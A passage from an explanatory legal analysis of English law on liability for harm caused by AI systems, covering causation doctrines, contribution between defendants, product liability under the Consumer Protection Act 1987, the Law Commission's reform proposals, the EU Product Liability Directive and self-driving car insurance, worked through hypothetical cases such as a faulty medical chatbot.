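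Running a model is also harder to arrange than reading a document. The developer will say that the model is a trade secret, and the judge may give only the experts access to it. This is workable, but it takes time and money. The patient's solicitors also have to decide whether to take the case before they see the results, so the association was right that the problem is worst before a claim begins.

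The evidence may be gone by then. Robolawyer, summarising the January draft, warned that a provider may not have logged what its system did or documented how it was set up. A cloud supplier may also have replaced the system with newer versions several times since it read the patient's scan.

### The ship's cook and the missing measurements

The New Law Journal notes that missing evidence usually hurts the claimant more than the defendant, because the claimant has the burden of proof. The taskforce's main answer is that a judge can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records helped create the uncertainty. In its draft, the taskforce relied on *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) for this.

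In an appeal over a ship's cook's hearing loss, Lord Justice Longmore said that when a defendant has made it difficult or impossible for a claimant to produce evidence, the court should judge the claimant's evidence "benevolently" and the defendant's critically. Thomas Keefe had been a ship's cook for more than 35 years when a 2004 test showed that noise had damaged his hearing, and he blamed his employer of more than 20 years. The company had a duty to measure the noise on its ships but hadn't done so. Keefe had described the noise in some detail, while a captain had said more generally that the boats weren't that noisy. Keefe died before the trial, and the judge rejected the claim, but his widow eventually won £3,000, according to Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle*.

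Later courts have kept this rule fairly narrow. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), another hearing loss claim, the Court of Appeal refused to extend it. Keoghs' *Lost in Time* (2019) called the decision good news for defendants.

The court went further in 2025, in a case about Elaine Johnstone, who had worked in an office near a garage workshop and died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Her husband argued that because the garage had no records of asbestos in the air, the judge should have accepted his expert's higher estimate of her exposure. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025) quotes the court's reasons for rejecting this. The records would have covered only about a fifth of her time at the garage, and the garage would probably have been entitled to destroy them decades before the trial. More importantly, the judge would have had to ignore his own findings about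 how much asbestos there was. The court thought that *Keefe* mattered most where a judge had to choose between two accounts of the facts and one side had hampered the other. Lord Justice Zacaroli, a member of the taskforce, was one of the three judges named in the Court of Appeal's *Alexander Johnstone -v- Fawcett's Garage* (2025).

*Keefe* could decide the case of the patient with the missed tumour if each side's expert has rebuilt the tool and the two disagree. If the developer deleted the original version, which would have settled the disagreement, a judge could reasonably prefer the patient's expert. The rule would give little help to a patient who has only the figure of 20 in 60, because she has no account of what happened that the judge could view favourably.

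She would also have to show that the developer should have kept the missing material. Makers of medical devices must keep technical documentation, but English law has no general rule requiring AI developers to preserve logs or old versions of a model. A judge might still decide that a careful developer would have kept them, at least after learning that a patient had complained.

The draft went a little beyond inferences, raising the possibility of "evidential presumptions" against defendants who failed to record what they should have, according to Robolawyer. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* reports that the firm's David McIlwaine also thought such presumptions might develop. Such a presumption would be a big step after the garage case, in which the Court of Appeal was plainly unwilling to let missing records decide the result.

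### When several parties add to one harm

A second way to address the problem is material contribution, which the taskforce added in the final text. According to Mishcon de Reya, the rule applies where several breaches led to a single harm but none was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A claimant then only has to prove that a party's breach materially contributed to the damage.

In the taskforce's example, two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, carelessly release the same amount of waste into a river. Together they push the pollution over a threshold. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise the example, the rule isn't strictly needed, because if removing either plant's waste would have kept the river below the threshold, each plant has caused the harm under the ordinary but-for test.

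Suppose three plants each release 40 kilograms of waste into a river, and 75 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. The waste from any two plants would have killed the fish, so they would have died even if one of the plants had released nothing. On a strict but-for test, none of the three is liable.

The rule comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), where a steelworker developed a lung disease after breathing in dust. His employer was to blame for only some of the dust, and the House of Lords held that it was enough for this "guilty" dust to have contributed materially to the disease. Courts have since used the rule in clinical negligence cases. In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008), a patient was too weak to stop herself choking on her own vomit and suffered brain damage. Poor hospital care and an illness that was nobody's fault had both weakened her, and she won without proving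 that proper care would have prevented the injury.

The taskforce says the Supreme Court has recently endorsed the principle more generally. The decision is probably *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), though neither Mishcon de Reya nor Mills & Reeve names it. Businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic were claiming on insurance policies, some of which covered the effects of an outbreak within 25 miles. The insurers argued the national lockdown would have happened even without local cases. The court rejected this argument, using the example of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. It thought each person had helped to cause the bus's destruction.

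If that is the decision, it gives the taskforce a good general argument but supports an injury claim less strongly. The court was interpreting contracts in which insurers had agreed to cover outbreaks of disease, whereas an AI developer hasn't agreed to compensate a stranger for harm that would have happened anyway.

The courts have also limited the material contribution rule in injury cases. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a man said that a solvent he used at work had contributed to his Parkinson's disease. The Court of Appeal accepted that the rule could apply to a disease that doesn't get worse with a larger dose. But it allowed the employer's appeal because the evidence that the solvent had contributed to the disease wasn't good enough, according to a summary by the law reports publisher ICLR. In *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025), the Court of Appeal said that judges should try to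 decide a case on the but-for test first, and turn to material contribution only if they can't reach an answer for either side.

Lawyers elsewhere want to extend the idea of material contribution much further. Garden Court Chambers' *Material contribution* discusses a New Zealand case in which the claimant, Smith, argued that companies should be liable for contributing to climate change even if the harm would have happened without them. A claim against several AI developers for a harm spread across millions of people might need a similar argument.

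Material contribution doesn't help the patient with a 33% chance. The High Court explained why on 12 January 2026, when it threw out the Covid-19 part of 23 claims over the deaths of care home residents. The families said that careless infection control had increased the amount of virus in the homes, but accepted that they couldn't prove any resident had caught the disease from the extra virus. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* explains that a claimant has to show a contribution to the injury itself, not just to the risk of it. Carelessness over the tool likewise raised the risk that the patient's condition would be missed, but it may have made no difference to her.

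The rule could help if both the developer and the radiologist had been careless. Suppose the patient's tumour was so faint that a radiologist would have seen it only with both a warning from the tool and a careful look at the image. The tool gave no warning, and the radiologist didn't open the image. The developer says a warning would have made no difference because the radiologist wouldn't have looked. The radiologist says looking would have made no difference because there was no warning. If both are right, neither is liable under the but-for test. A judge would want to avoid that result, and material contribution might offer a way to do so, although it applies more easily to dust in a man's lungs than to two failures to act.

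### Mesothelioma and the risk of harm

A different rule allows a claimant to rely on risk alone. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma. Doctors couldn't identify which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so every employer would have escaped liability under the but-for test. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer's breach to have materially increased the risk of the disease.

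According to CMS, a claimant now needs to show that it is not yet scientifically possible to prove that any particular cause more likely than not led to her injury. She must also show that the defendant exposed her to a real risk of that type of injury, and that this risk led to the injury. The increase in risk can't be tiny. In Elaine Johnstone's case, the judge found that the garage had increased her risk by 0.1% or less, which was too little.

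Courts have rarely applied *Fairchild* to anything other than mesothelioma, and according to A&O Shearman, nobody has used it outside personal injury. The taskforce notes that some people think it shouldn't be so limited, and sees it as a possible model for cases with a "systematic impossibility of proving causation".

If a court did extend the *Fairchild* rule to the patient with the 33% chance, she would probably get a third of her damages. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that a defendant under *Fairchild* is liable only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this a few months later, but only for mesothelioma. Suppose full damages for a missed tumour are £300,000. All 60 patients could claim £100,000 each, and the developer would pay £6 million, which equals the loss it caused to the 20 patients whose tumours a better tool would have caught. The but-for test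 is much less accurate. Under it, the developer pays nothing if the better tool would have missed 40 of the tumours, and £18 million if it would have missed 20, although its carelessness would then have cost patients £12 million.

That is a decent argument for extending the rule, but the patient would struggle to meet its first condition. If experts can run her scan through a corrected tool, causation isn't impossible to prove. If they can't because the developer deleted the model, she has the same problem as the care home families. In the High Court's judgment in *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State for Health* (2026), Master Davison told them: "Their difficulty is not, in truth, scientific impossibility; it is lack of evidence." The families had relied on the absence of tests early in the pandemic and on incomplete records, which closely resemble missing logs. His decision doesn't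 bind other High Court judges, but his distinction follows from the wording of the rule.

The patient would have a better argument for relaxing the but-for test if repeated training runs gave different answers about her scan and further work could not show which answer a careful developer's tool would have given. But the House of Lords refused to relax the test for delayed diagnosis in *Hotson* and *Gregg*, so the Supreme Court would probably have to decide whether AI justified a different result.

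### The injury lawyers' doubts and the taskforce's confidence

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers wasn't confident that judges would relax the causation rules for AI. It was most worried about cases with no obvious human mistake, such as those where biased training data or an unpredictable chain of decisions inside the system caused the harm. It wanted clear direction from judges and more attention to the gap between what a developer knows and what an injured person can find out.

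The association was responding to a draft in which the taskforce had said that the difficulties with opaque AI "are neither more severe nor different in kind" from those in other fields. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce kept this view in July, but greatly expanded its discussion and recognised that causation would probably be among the most heavily contested questions. It also pointed out that in many cases the system's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. If a radiologist approves a scan without opening it, causation depends on what she would have seen if she had opened it, and how the model works internally is irrelevant.

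At the launch, Matthew Lavy said the consultation had attracted questions about "liability gaps", including the problem of proving causation. The Law Gazette reported that he accepted that absolute certainty might have to wait for decided cases, but considered the gap more theoretical than real because courts had already found ways to deal with difficult cases such as mesothelioma claims. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* agrees that causation is unlikely to need entirely new legal approaches. This view carries some weight because Hausfeld is a law firm best known for representing claimants.

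The taskforce is right that opacity isn't new. Doctors often can't say why one patient recovered and another didn't, and courts regularly decide such cases. But mesothelioma is an awkward example to rely on, because the special rule from *Fairchild* still applies to little else almost 25 years later. Claimants who tried to use it for Covid-19 lost a few days before the taskforce published its draft. *Fairchild* shows that English judges can make an exception when the alternative seems intolerable, but a solicitor can't use it to predict whether they will make one in a particular AI case.

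AI cases also differ from many medical cases in who holds the evidence. A patient's own doctors can examine her, and the hospital has to keep notes about her. An AI developer may hold the only copy of the model and can decide how long to keep it. *Keefe* gives the developer some reason to preserve evidence, but if its tool often fails, it might rationally prefer a judge's suspicion to a complete log. Parliament or a regulator could remove that incentive by requiring developers to keep records, without changing the law of causation.

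### Dividing the bill between defendants

If several defendants caused the same harm, the patient can generally recover all her damages from any one of them. Suppose she wins £300,000, and the judge considers the application developer 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the developer of the underlying model 20%. She can collect the whole amount from the hospital, which then claims contributions of £150,000 and £60,000 from the other two. If the application developer is bankrupt, the hospital and the model developer bear the shortfall rather than the patient.

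The hospital can claim contribution only from someone who was also liable to the patient, so it cannot recover this way from a model developer that owed her no duty of care, however faulty the model was. It may also face the same difficulty of proof as the patient. A hospital that is liable under a non-delegable duty has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, perhaps with the same logs missing. It is better placed than the patient to do this, because it has a contract with the developer and can insist on access to records when it buys the tool.

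A business may want to compensate people before anyone sues. In *URS v BDW* (2025), a housebuilder paid to repair unsafe blocks of flats and sued the engineers who had designed them. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Supreme Court addresses recoverability of voluntarily incurred loss in negligence* reports that the court found no general rule against recovering "voluntary" losses. The court also allowed the housebuilder to seek a contribution even though no owner had made a claim against it. A bank that discovers a fault in its AI system and repays its customers straight away may therefore be able to recover some of the money from the supplier, provided both would have been liable to the customers.

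### The driver who knew the road

A claimant's own carelessness can reduce their damages. The taskforce gives the example of a driver who asks an AI system to plan his route and is harmed on the way. Mishcon de Reya reports that a court would probably reduce his damages for contributory negligence if he knew that the route would expose him to significant hazards and that another route would avoid them.

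Suppose the route takes him through a ford that he knows is dangerous after rain, when he could have crossed a bridge two miles away. He loses £40,000, and the judge considers him half to blame, so he gets £20,000. If he had never driven there before and it was dark, he might well get the full amount. For comparison, under *Froom v Butcher* (1976), passengers who don't wear a seat belt typically lose 25% of their damages if a belt would have prevented their injuries altogether.

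The driver's knowledge may matter more than the example suggests. If he saw that the ford had flooded and drove in anyway, the developer could argue that the driver's decision was an intervening act and that the developer is therefore not liable to him.

According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects contributory negligence to arise more often in business, for example when a user ignores instructions or fails to step in once errors appear. Mills & Reeve notes that it is less likely to count against people who use AI privately. This distinction seems fair, because a wholesaler whose system has ordered ten times too much milk should be monitoring it afterwards, whereas few people check their phone's directions against a map.

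The supplier may lose this defence because of its contract. In *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to reduce damages for contributory negligence where the defendant had broken a strict contractual promise. If a supplier guarantees that its system's orders will be within 10% of actual demand, it can't have the damages reduced because the wholesaler should have noticed the first mistake. It can still argue that the wholesaler, once it knew about Monday's milk order, could reasonably have avoided the loss from Tuesday's.

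## Whether software should carry no-fault liability

A patient who sues a developer in negligence has to prove that the developer was careless, often with evidence that only the developer holds. She would not have to prove carelessness under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (CPA), but the taskforce thinks the Act probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical object, such as a smart fridge. Parliament seems more likely to close this gap than any other the taskforce describes.

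### How a claim under the 1987 Act works

The claimant must show that a product had a defect and that the defect caused damage of a kind the Act covers. "Product" means goods or electricity, and includes components, so a fridge and its compressor are both products.

A product is defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". The judge considers, among other things, how the manufacturer marketed it, what warnings came with it and how people were likely to use it. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), a twelve-year-old boy was attaching a sleeping bag to a pushchair when an elastic strap sprang back and its buckle hit him in the eye. The Court of Appeal held that Mothercare hadn't been negligent, because nobody knew of any similar accident. Mothercare still had to pay under the CPA, because the public could expect a safer strap.

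Judges have varied in how generously they apply the test to claimants. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions won, even though for much of the period no screening could detect the virus in donated blood. The judge thought it irrelevant that the authority couldn't have avoided the risk. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a man lost his claim over a steel part of his artificial hip that broke after three years. The judge weighed the design's risks against its benefits and said that whether anyone could have avoided the risk might sometimes matter, which brings the test closer to negligence.

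Besides death and injury, the Act covers damage to private property if it comes to more than £275. If a £900 fridge sets fire to a kitchen and does £30,000 of damage, the householder can claim for the kitchen but not for the fridge. A restaurant can't claim for its kitchen, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss.

Two of a manufacturer's defences matter most for AI. The manufacturer isn't liable if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. It also isn't liable if, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, nobody could have expected a maker of such products to discover the defect. This second defence failed for Mothercare because a simple test would have revealed the danger.

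The claimant generally has three years to sue from the date she is injured or, if later, the date she could reasonably have known that she had a claim. An outer limit, called the long-stop, extinguishes her claim under the Act ten years after the manufacturer supplied the product, even if her injury appeared only a week earlier.

### A fridge, a disc and a download

In the taskforce's example of a fridge that burns down a house, the householder doesn't have to explain what went wrong inside the fridge. *Hufford v Samsung Electronics* (2014) supports this. A man blamed his fridge-freezer for a fire at his home, and the judge accepted that he didn't need to identify the precise fault. He still lost because he couldn't prove that the fire had started inside the appliance.

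The householder has this claim because a fridge counts as goods. Software on its own is much harder to fit into the Act. The Act also covers electricity, but Clyde & Co reports that the taskforce rejects the argument that an AI system is electricity merely because electrical processes carry its output.

The usual starting point is a judge's remark in the *St Albans* case, which concerned the council's faulty tax program. He thought a disc carrying a program was goods but the program itself was not. In line with this, Shoosmiths' *new tech old law ukjt considers liability for ai harm*, a law firm's summary of the January draft, uses a CD-ROM as its example of a physical product containing AI. A company that posted a dangerous medical program to its customers on a disc could therefore be strictly liable, while one that let them download it probably wouldn't be, and it is hard to think of a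 good reason for the difference.

The taskforce is right to say "probably", though. In 2018 the Court of Appeal decided in *Computer Associates v The Software Incubator* that a downloaded program wasn't goods under the rules that protect commercial agents. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2021. The CPA implemented a 1985 EU directive, so a claimant could cite the European ruling, but it concerned different legislation and English judges no longer have to follow that court's rulings.

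If the CPA doesn't apply and nobody was careless or promised a result, the person who suffers a loss usually bears it, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* says of the draft. Suppose there is nothing wrong with the householder's fridge, but she downloads another company's energy-saving app, which switches the compressor on and off until it catches fire. If that company tested its app properly and promised nothing, she or her home insurer bears the £30,000 loss. If the fridge's own software had caused the fire, she could have claimed from the manufacturer.

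### When an update causes the fire

In the draft, the taskforce said it "would not expect an AI system to cause complications in a product liability case". The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers expected many complications, even in the case of the fridge.

One of the association's worries was how the householder would find the right defendant among the manufacturer, the maker of the AI chip and a foreign importer. The CPA gives her more help than the association suggests. If she asks the shop who made or imported the fridge and it doesn't tell her within a reasonable time, she can sue the shop.

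A mistake about who made a product can still defeat a claim, however. In *O'Byrne v Aventis Pasteur* (2010), lawyers for a boy with brain damage mistakenly sued a British company over a vaccine made by its French parent. By the time they sued the parent, slightly more than ten years had passed since it supplied the vaccine, and the Supreme Court refused to let them substitute the parent for the British company.

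The association's questions about software updates are harder to answer. It asked whether an update could change a product so much that the original producer was no longer responsible for the risk. It also asked whether the ten years would run from the sale of the fridge or from the update.

Suppose the manufacturer supplied the fridge in March 2019, sent it a faulty update in January 2029, and the fridge caught fire that April. If the ten years ran from the supply of the fridge, the householder lost her claim in March 2029, a month before the fire. If the update started a new period, she has until 2039. Under the present Act, the period more likely runs from the supply of the fridge, because an update sent over the internet probably isn't a product and so wouldn't start a new period.

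Even if the fire had happened in 2025, the manufacturer could argue that the fridge was sound when it left the factory and that the defect arrived later. The householder might reply that a fridge which accepts dangerous instructions was defective from the start. A judge could well agree, but the householder would then have to argue about how the software works, which the CPA was supposed to spare her. The taskforce claims that it makes no difference whether an AI system or an ordinary part caused the fire. This is right for the software that came with the fridge, but doubtful for anything the manufacturer sent afterwards.

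### What the Law Commission proposes

On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation, running until 14 January 2027, on proposals that would change most of these answers. According to the project's web page, *Product liability*, the definition of "product" would include software and AI systems whether they are supplied inside an object or over the internet. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Law Commission had left the question open, asking only whether the definition needed reform because digital technologies are intangible.

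The wider definition of "product" would also cover the design features of social media and other online platforms. An endless feed, or a midnight alert that draws a teenager back to the app, could then be a defective product if it injured her. This goes well beyond AI and may be the most controversial item on the list.

The Law Commission would treat any form of digital delivery as supply, because making software a product wouldn't achieve much if downloads didn't count. It would also clarify who is liable after somebody substantially modifies a product. If the producer makes the modification, the ten-year period would start again. Whether this saves the householder's claim depends on what counts as substantial. The update that causes the fire might not qualify if it changes only one temperature setting, even though an update that lets the fridge order milk might.

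The long-stop would be 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear. This matters more for drugs and implants than for most software, but a tool that wrongly sets a child's radiotherapy dose could cause a cancer that doctors find two decades later.

The list of possible defendants would grow to include online marketplaces, foreign manufacturers' authorised representatives in the UK, and fulfilment service providers, which store, pack and send goods for other sellers. If a woman buys a robot lawnmower from a seller in Shenzhen and it cuts her foot, she could then have a defendant in the UK.

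The consumer group Which? is campaigning for tougher rules on online marketplaces. Walsh, in *It's time to finally stop unsafe products being sold online*, writes that marketplaces have consistently failed to stop the sale of potentially dangerous products. But there is an economic argument for caution. Dawid, Kashefi and Muehlheusser (2026), in *Platform Liability, Product Safety and Optimal Pricing*, modelled a platform that sets the price while independent sellers decide how safe to be. A platform that shares the cost of accidents may cut its price to attract customers, and sellers take more care when they have more customers to gain. In the model, making the platform liable is worthwhile only if it leads to lower prices. Their examples are ride-hailing and online health care. The result may not hold for app stores, where developers usually set their own prices.

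Claimants can struggle to prove a defect in a technically complex product. For cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, the Law Commission therefore proposes a rebuttable presumption, under which the judge would assume that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. It also proposes a "risk-sharing mechanism" for these cases. If risk-sharing means dividing the loss between the parties, as the name suggests, it could help the patient with a 33% chance of proving causation, who gets nothing under the but-for test. But judges may decide that missing records and two experts who disagree are not exceptional difficulties, which would exclude her.

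The remaining proposals would create a new framework for psychiatric harm claims. They would also let people claim for lost or corrupted data, such as family photographs that a backup program has wiped, and for property that they use both privately and for work, such as a plumber's van. The existing defences would stay, adapted for digital products.

These proposals are provisional. Business and consumer groups still have several weeks to respond, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, after which Parliament would have to act on them. Osborne Clarke reports that earlier consultations by the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the government's product safety regulator, indicated support for reform. According to Freshfields, the Commission's terms of reference had already described the present regime as "no longer fit for purpose".

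The taskforce and the Law Commission were doing different jobs, so the proposal isn't a direct rebuke to the taskforce. The taskforce said that AI doesn't require a new liability regime, while the Law Commission proposes to widen an existing one, for lawnmowers and social media as well as AI. Still, this part of the reform would be unnecessary if existing law were enough for people injured by software.

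### What the European Union has done

The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the EU's rules since 1985 as an attempt to balance the interests of consumers and producers. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, shifts that balance towards consumers. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the barrister Stevens (2025) calls it "far more favourable to claimants" than the old directive.

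The directive treats software, including AI systems and updates, as a product. It does the same for digital services that a product depends on, such as the live traffic data a satnav uses. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A producer can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the product was supplied if the defect came from an update under the producer's control, so the householder whose fridge caught fire after an update wouldn't face that argument.

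The directive also lets a judge order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has shown enough to make her claim plausible. The judge presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

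A broader presumption applies in technically complex cases if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. Freshfields points out that they can help the claimant with both causation and the defect, whereas the presumption on the Law Commission's list covers only the defect.

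The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data, and it extends the ten-year limit to 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear. The Law Commission's proposals are similar on all these points. Freshfields' *What's next for UK product liability?* (2025) noted that the Commission was considering a longer limit partly because manufacturers can keep upgrading products based on new technology.

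The new rules will take time to have much effect because they apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (Weightmans, *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*).

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have created a presumption about causation and let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. As a result, the EU has common rules for injuries caused by a chatbot, but someone whose job application a program wrongly rejects must rely mainly on national fault law and on discrimination law.

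### One wrong answer about a painkiller

The differences are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a woman in Leeds who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a medical chatbot app whether she can also take ibuprofen for her knee pain. It says yes. Taking both raises the risk of internal bleeding, and ten days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. Her damages would be £60,000. A British company built the app on an American model.

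Under current English law, the app probably isn't a product, so she would normally sue the British company in negligence. If the company never checked what its chatbot said about warfarin, she has a good case. But if it asked the chatbot about warfarin and ibuprofen 500 times before launch and got the right answer every time, it may have done everything a competent developer would do, in which case she would get nothing.

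If she paid for the app, she may have a better claim in contract. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a trader supplies for a price must be of satisfactory quality, which includes safety. The trader is liable for a breach even if it took care. The company would probably argue that a chatbot running on its own computers is a service, for which the Act requires only reasonable care and skill. No court has settled this. Somebody who used a free version would generally have no such claim.

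The Law Commission's proposals would treat the app as a product. The woman would no longer have to prove carelessness, but she would have to show that the app was less safe than the public could expect. Because she has the conversation on her phone, she may not need a presumption to prove what the chatbot told her. The parties would then argue about whether one wrong answer makes the app defective.

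Suppose the app answers a million questions a year about combining medicines and 20 of the answers cause serious injuries, while a telephone line staffed by pharmacists might have caused 50 by answering the same questions. The company could cite *Wilkes* to argue that an app safer than a pharmacist isn't defective. The woman could argue that nobody would accept that answer from a pharmacist, and that the number of correct answers other people received is irrelevant. The claimants in the hepatitis C case won with a similar argument, although most of the blood was clean.

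This difficulty arises because a chatbot's faults lie in how it behaves, unlike a crack in a handlebar. Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026) that AI products are hard to assess under the usual test because they show "behavior" and don't just have a condition. The law has standards for the behaviour of people and companies, but not of products. If judges fill the gap by comparing the chatbot with a competent pharmacist, they will be applying a test much like negligence to the software, though the developer's own care would still be irrelevant.

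The company might also argue that it supplied information and that information isn't a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The recitals to the new directive, which explain its purpose, also state that information is not a product.

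The comparison is imperfect because the newspaper printed what its columnist had written, whereas the chatbot produced the answer itself, and producing such answers is the app's whole function. A judge could reasonably treat the answer as a malfunction. If judges don't, much of the reform won't apply to medical chatbots, even though many people will assume it was meant for them. The Law Commission should settle the point in its final report.

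The company's defence about the state of knowledge would probably fail if the chatbot gave the wrong answer every time someone asked, because the company could have discovered the problem by typing in the question. The defence would have a better chance if the chatbot gave that answer only once in a million conversations, for reasons nobody understood.

The EU directive would give the woman similar rights and more help with evidence. If the company denied that its chatbot often gave this answer, she could obtain its test results, or a presumption in her favour if it refused to hand them over. But she lives in Leeds, so English law would normally govern her claim. A user in Lyon injured by the same British app could normally rely on the directive, provided the app was new enough.

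| | English law now | Law Commission's proposals | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the app a product? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026 |
| What must the user prove? | Carelessness or a broken contract, and causation | A defect and causation | A defect and causation |
| Special help with evidence | None | Presumption of defect and risk-sharing in exceptional cases | Disclosure, and presumptions of defect and causation |
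| Outer time limit | None for a negligence claim over an injury | 10 years, or 25 for latent harm | 10 years, or 25 for latent injury |

A wider CPA could also change the American model developer's position, and for foundation model developers this may be the most important consequence of treating software as a product. In negligence, the woman would first have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, which is doubtful for a model with thousands of uses. The CPA requires no such duty, and it makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If the model counted as a component, its developer's main defence would be that the defect came entirely from the British company's design of the app or from instructions that company had given.

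### Cars that drive themselves

For self-driving cars, Parliament has already gone further than any of these rules. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car can claim from the car's insurer without proving that the driver was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The insurer is much better placed than the pedestrian to argue about software, because it can afford experts and may have dozens of claims about the same model of car. Under the Act, if the car's owner knowingly fails to install a safety-critical software update and is hurt as a result, the insurer may be able to refuse to pay him, but it still has to pay an injured pedestrian.

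The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers complained that the taskforce's draft didn't mention the 2018 Act, and said the Act wasn't working as Parliament intended. The Act's scheme applies only to vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and as of February 2026 it had listed none. Cars on British roads were already controlling their own steering and speed while a person supervised them.

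If one of those cars swerves into a cyclist and the driver should have stopped it, the driver is negligent and his ordinary insurance pays. If nobody could have reacted in time, the cyclist must claim against the manufacturer under the CPA. The 2018 Act would have made that claim unnecessary, but only if the car had been on the list and driving itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with an authorisation system, but a car that needs a person to watch the road would still fall outside the strict-liability scheme.

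The association wants the scheme to cover every vehicle with automated driving features, even if those features were off at the time of the collision. Covering all such vehicles is a sensible answer to the cyclist's problem. But if the scheme applied even when the features were off, someone hit by a driver who was not at fault would be compensated if the car had a self-steering mode, but not if it was an older model without one. That is an argument for no-fault insurance on all cars, which Parliament has never adopted.

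The taskforce seems to have done little, if anything, about the complaint. The 2018 Act isn't among the four additions that Mishcon de Reya identified in the final text, although the taskforce still uses a self-driving vehicle as an example of a product under the CPA. A reader who learned only about the CPA from this would misunderstand the law on self-driving cars, because victims are meant to turn to the insurer first.

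### Who should bear the cost

Much of the case for making software developers strictly liable is that they can bear the loss more easily than the people their software injures. If the medical app has 400,000 subscribers and its wrong answers cause 20 injuries a year at £60,000 each, the company could cover all of them by charging each subscriber another £3 a year, whereas the woman in Leeds would have to bear her £60,000 loss alone.

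Current law also gives businesses an odd reason to prefer software to people. If the pharmacists on the telephone line carelessly injure 50 callers, their employer pays £3 million. If it replaces them with a well-tested chatbot that injures 20, it may pay nothing. The chatbot's greater safety is a good reason to prefer it, but the employer doesn't need the added incentive of leaving 20 injured people uncompensated. Under strict liability, it would compensate them and still pay £1.8 million less in damages than it would with the pharmacists.

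The main objection, made by Ramakrishnan, is that developers would hold back useful products. The research on other industries is mixed. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs tended to innovate more as those costs rose, presumably because they were designing safer products. Only very high costs reduced innovation.

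*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2018) reports a more worrying result for AI. Patients in the United States sued over failed jaw implants, and when the manufacturer went bankrupt, they sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap material for the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants because the market was tiny compared with the risk. Innovation in implants fell sharply. A model developer might similarly decide that a few medical start-ups aren't worth the liability risk and ban all medical uses, which would deprive some patients of a tool that would have helped them.

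But English damages are much lower than American ones, and juries almost never decide injury claims here, so the danger is probably smaller. Parliament could reduce it further by protecting component suppliers that had no part in designing the finished product. Congress gave implant suppliers similar protection in 1998. A British developer that sells in France or Germany will face strict liability there anyway, so similar rules at home would add only a modest cost.

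In an earlier consultation response, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) warned that a British regime separate from the EU's would burden businesses and consumers, and might make some products more expensive or unavailable. It predicted that most manufacturers would follow EU standards because the British market is far smaller.

Uncertainty may be a stronger objection to strict liability than harm to innovation. A developer can insure against strict liability if it knows roughly what it will have to pay for, but that is hard while nobody knows whether a chatbot is defective whenever it gives a dangerous answer or only when it gives more of them than a pharmacist would. The Law Commission promises a clearer framework for deciding what a defect is, and for AI the reform depends more on that framework than on the definition of a product.

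Even a generous version would leave out the most common business losses. The flower grower's orchids are commercial property, and the grandmother tricked out of £8,000 with a cloned voice lost only money. The government has begun to consider part of this gap. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government promised in its October budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable when insecure technology lets hackers in, building on the Law Commission's review. The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion, mostly in the kind of loss the CPA has never covered.

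## When professionals are liable for using AI or for not using it

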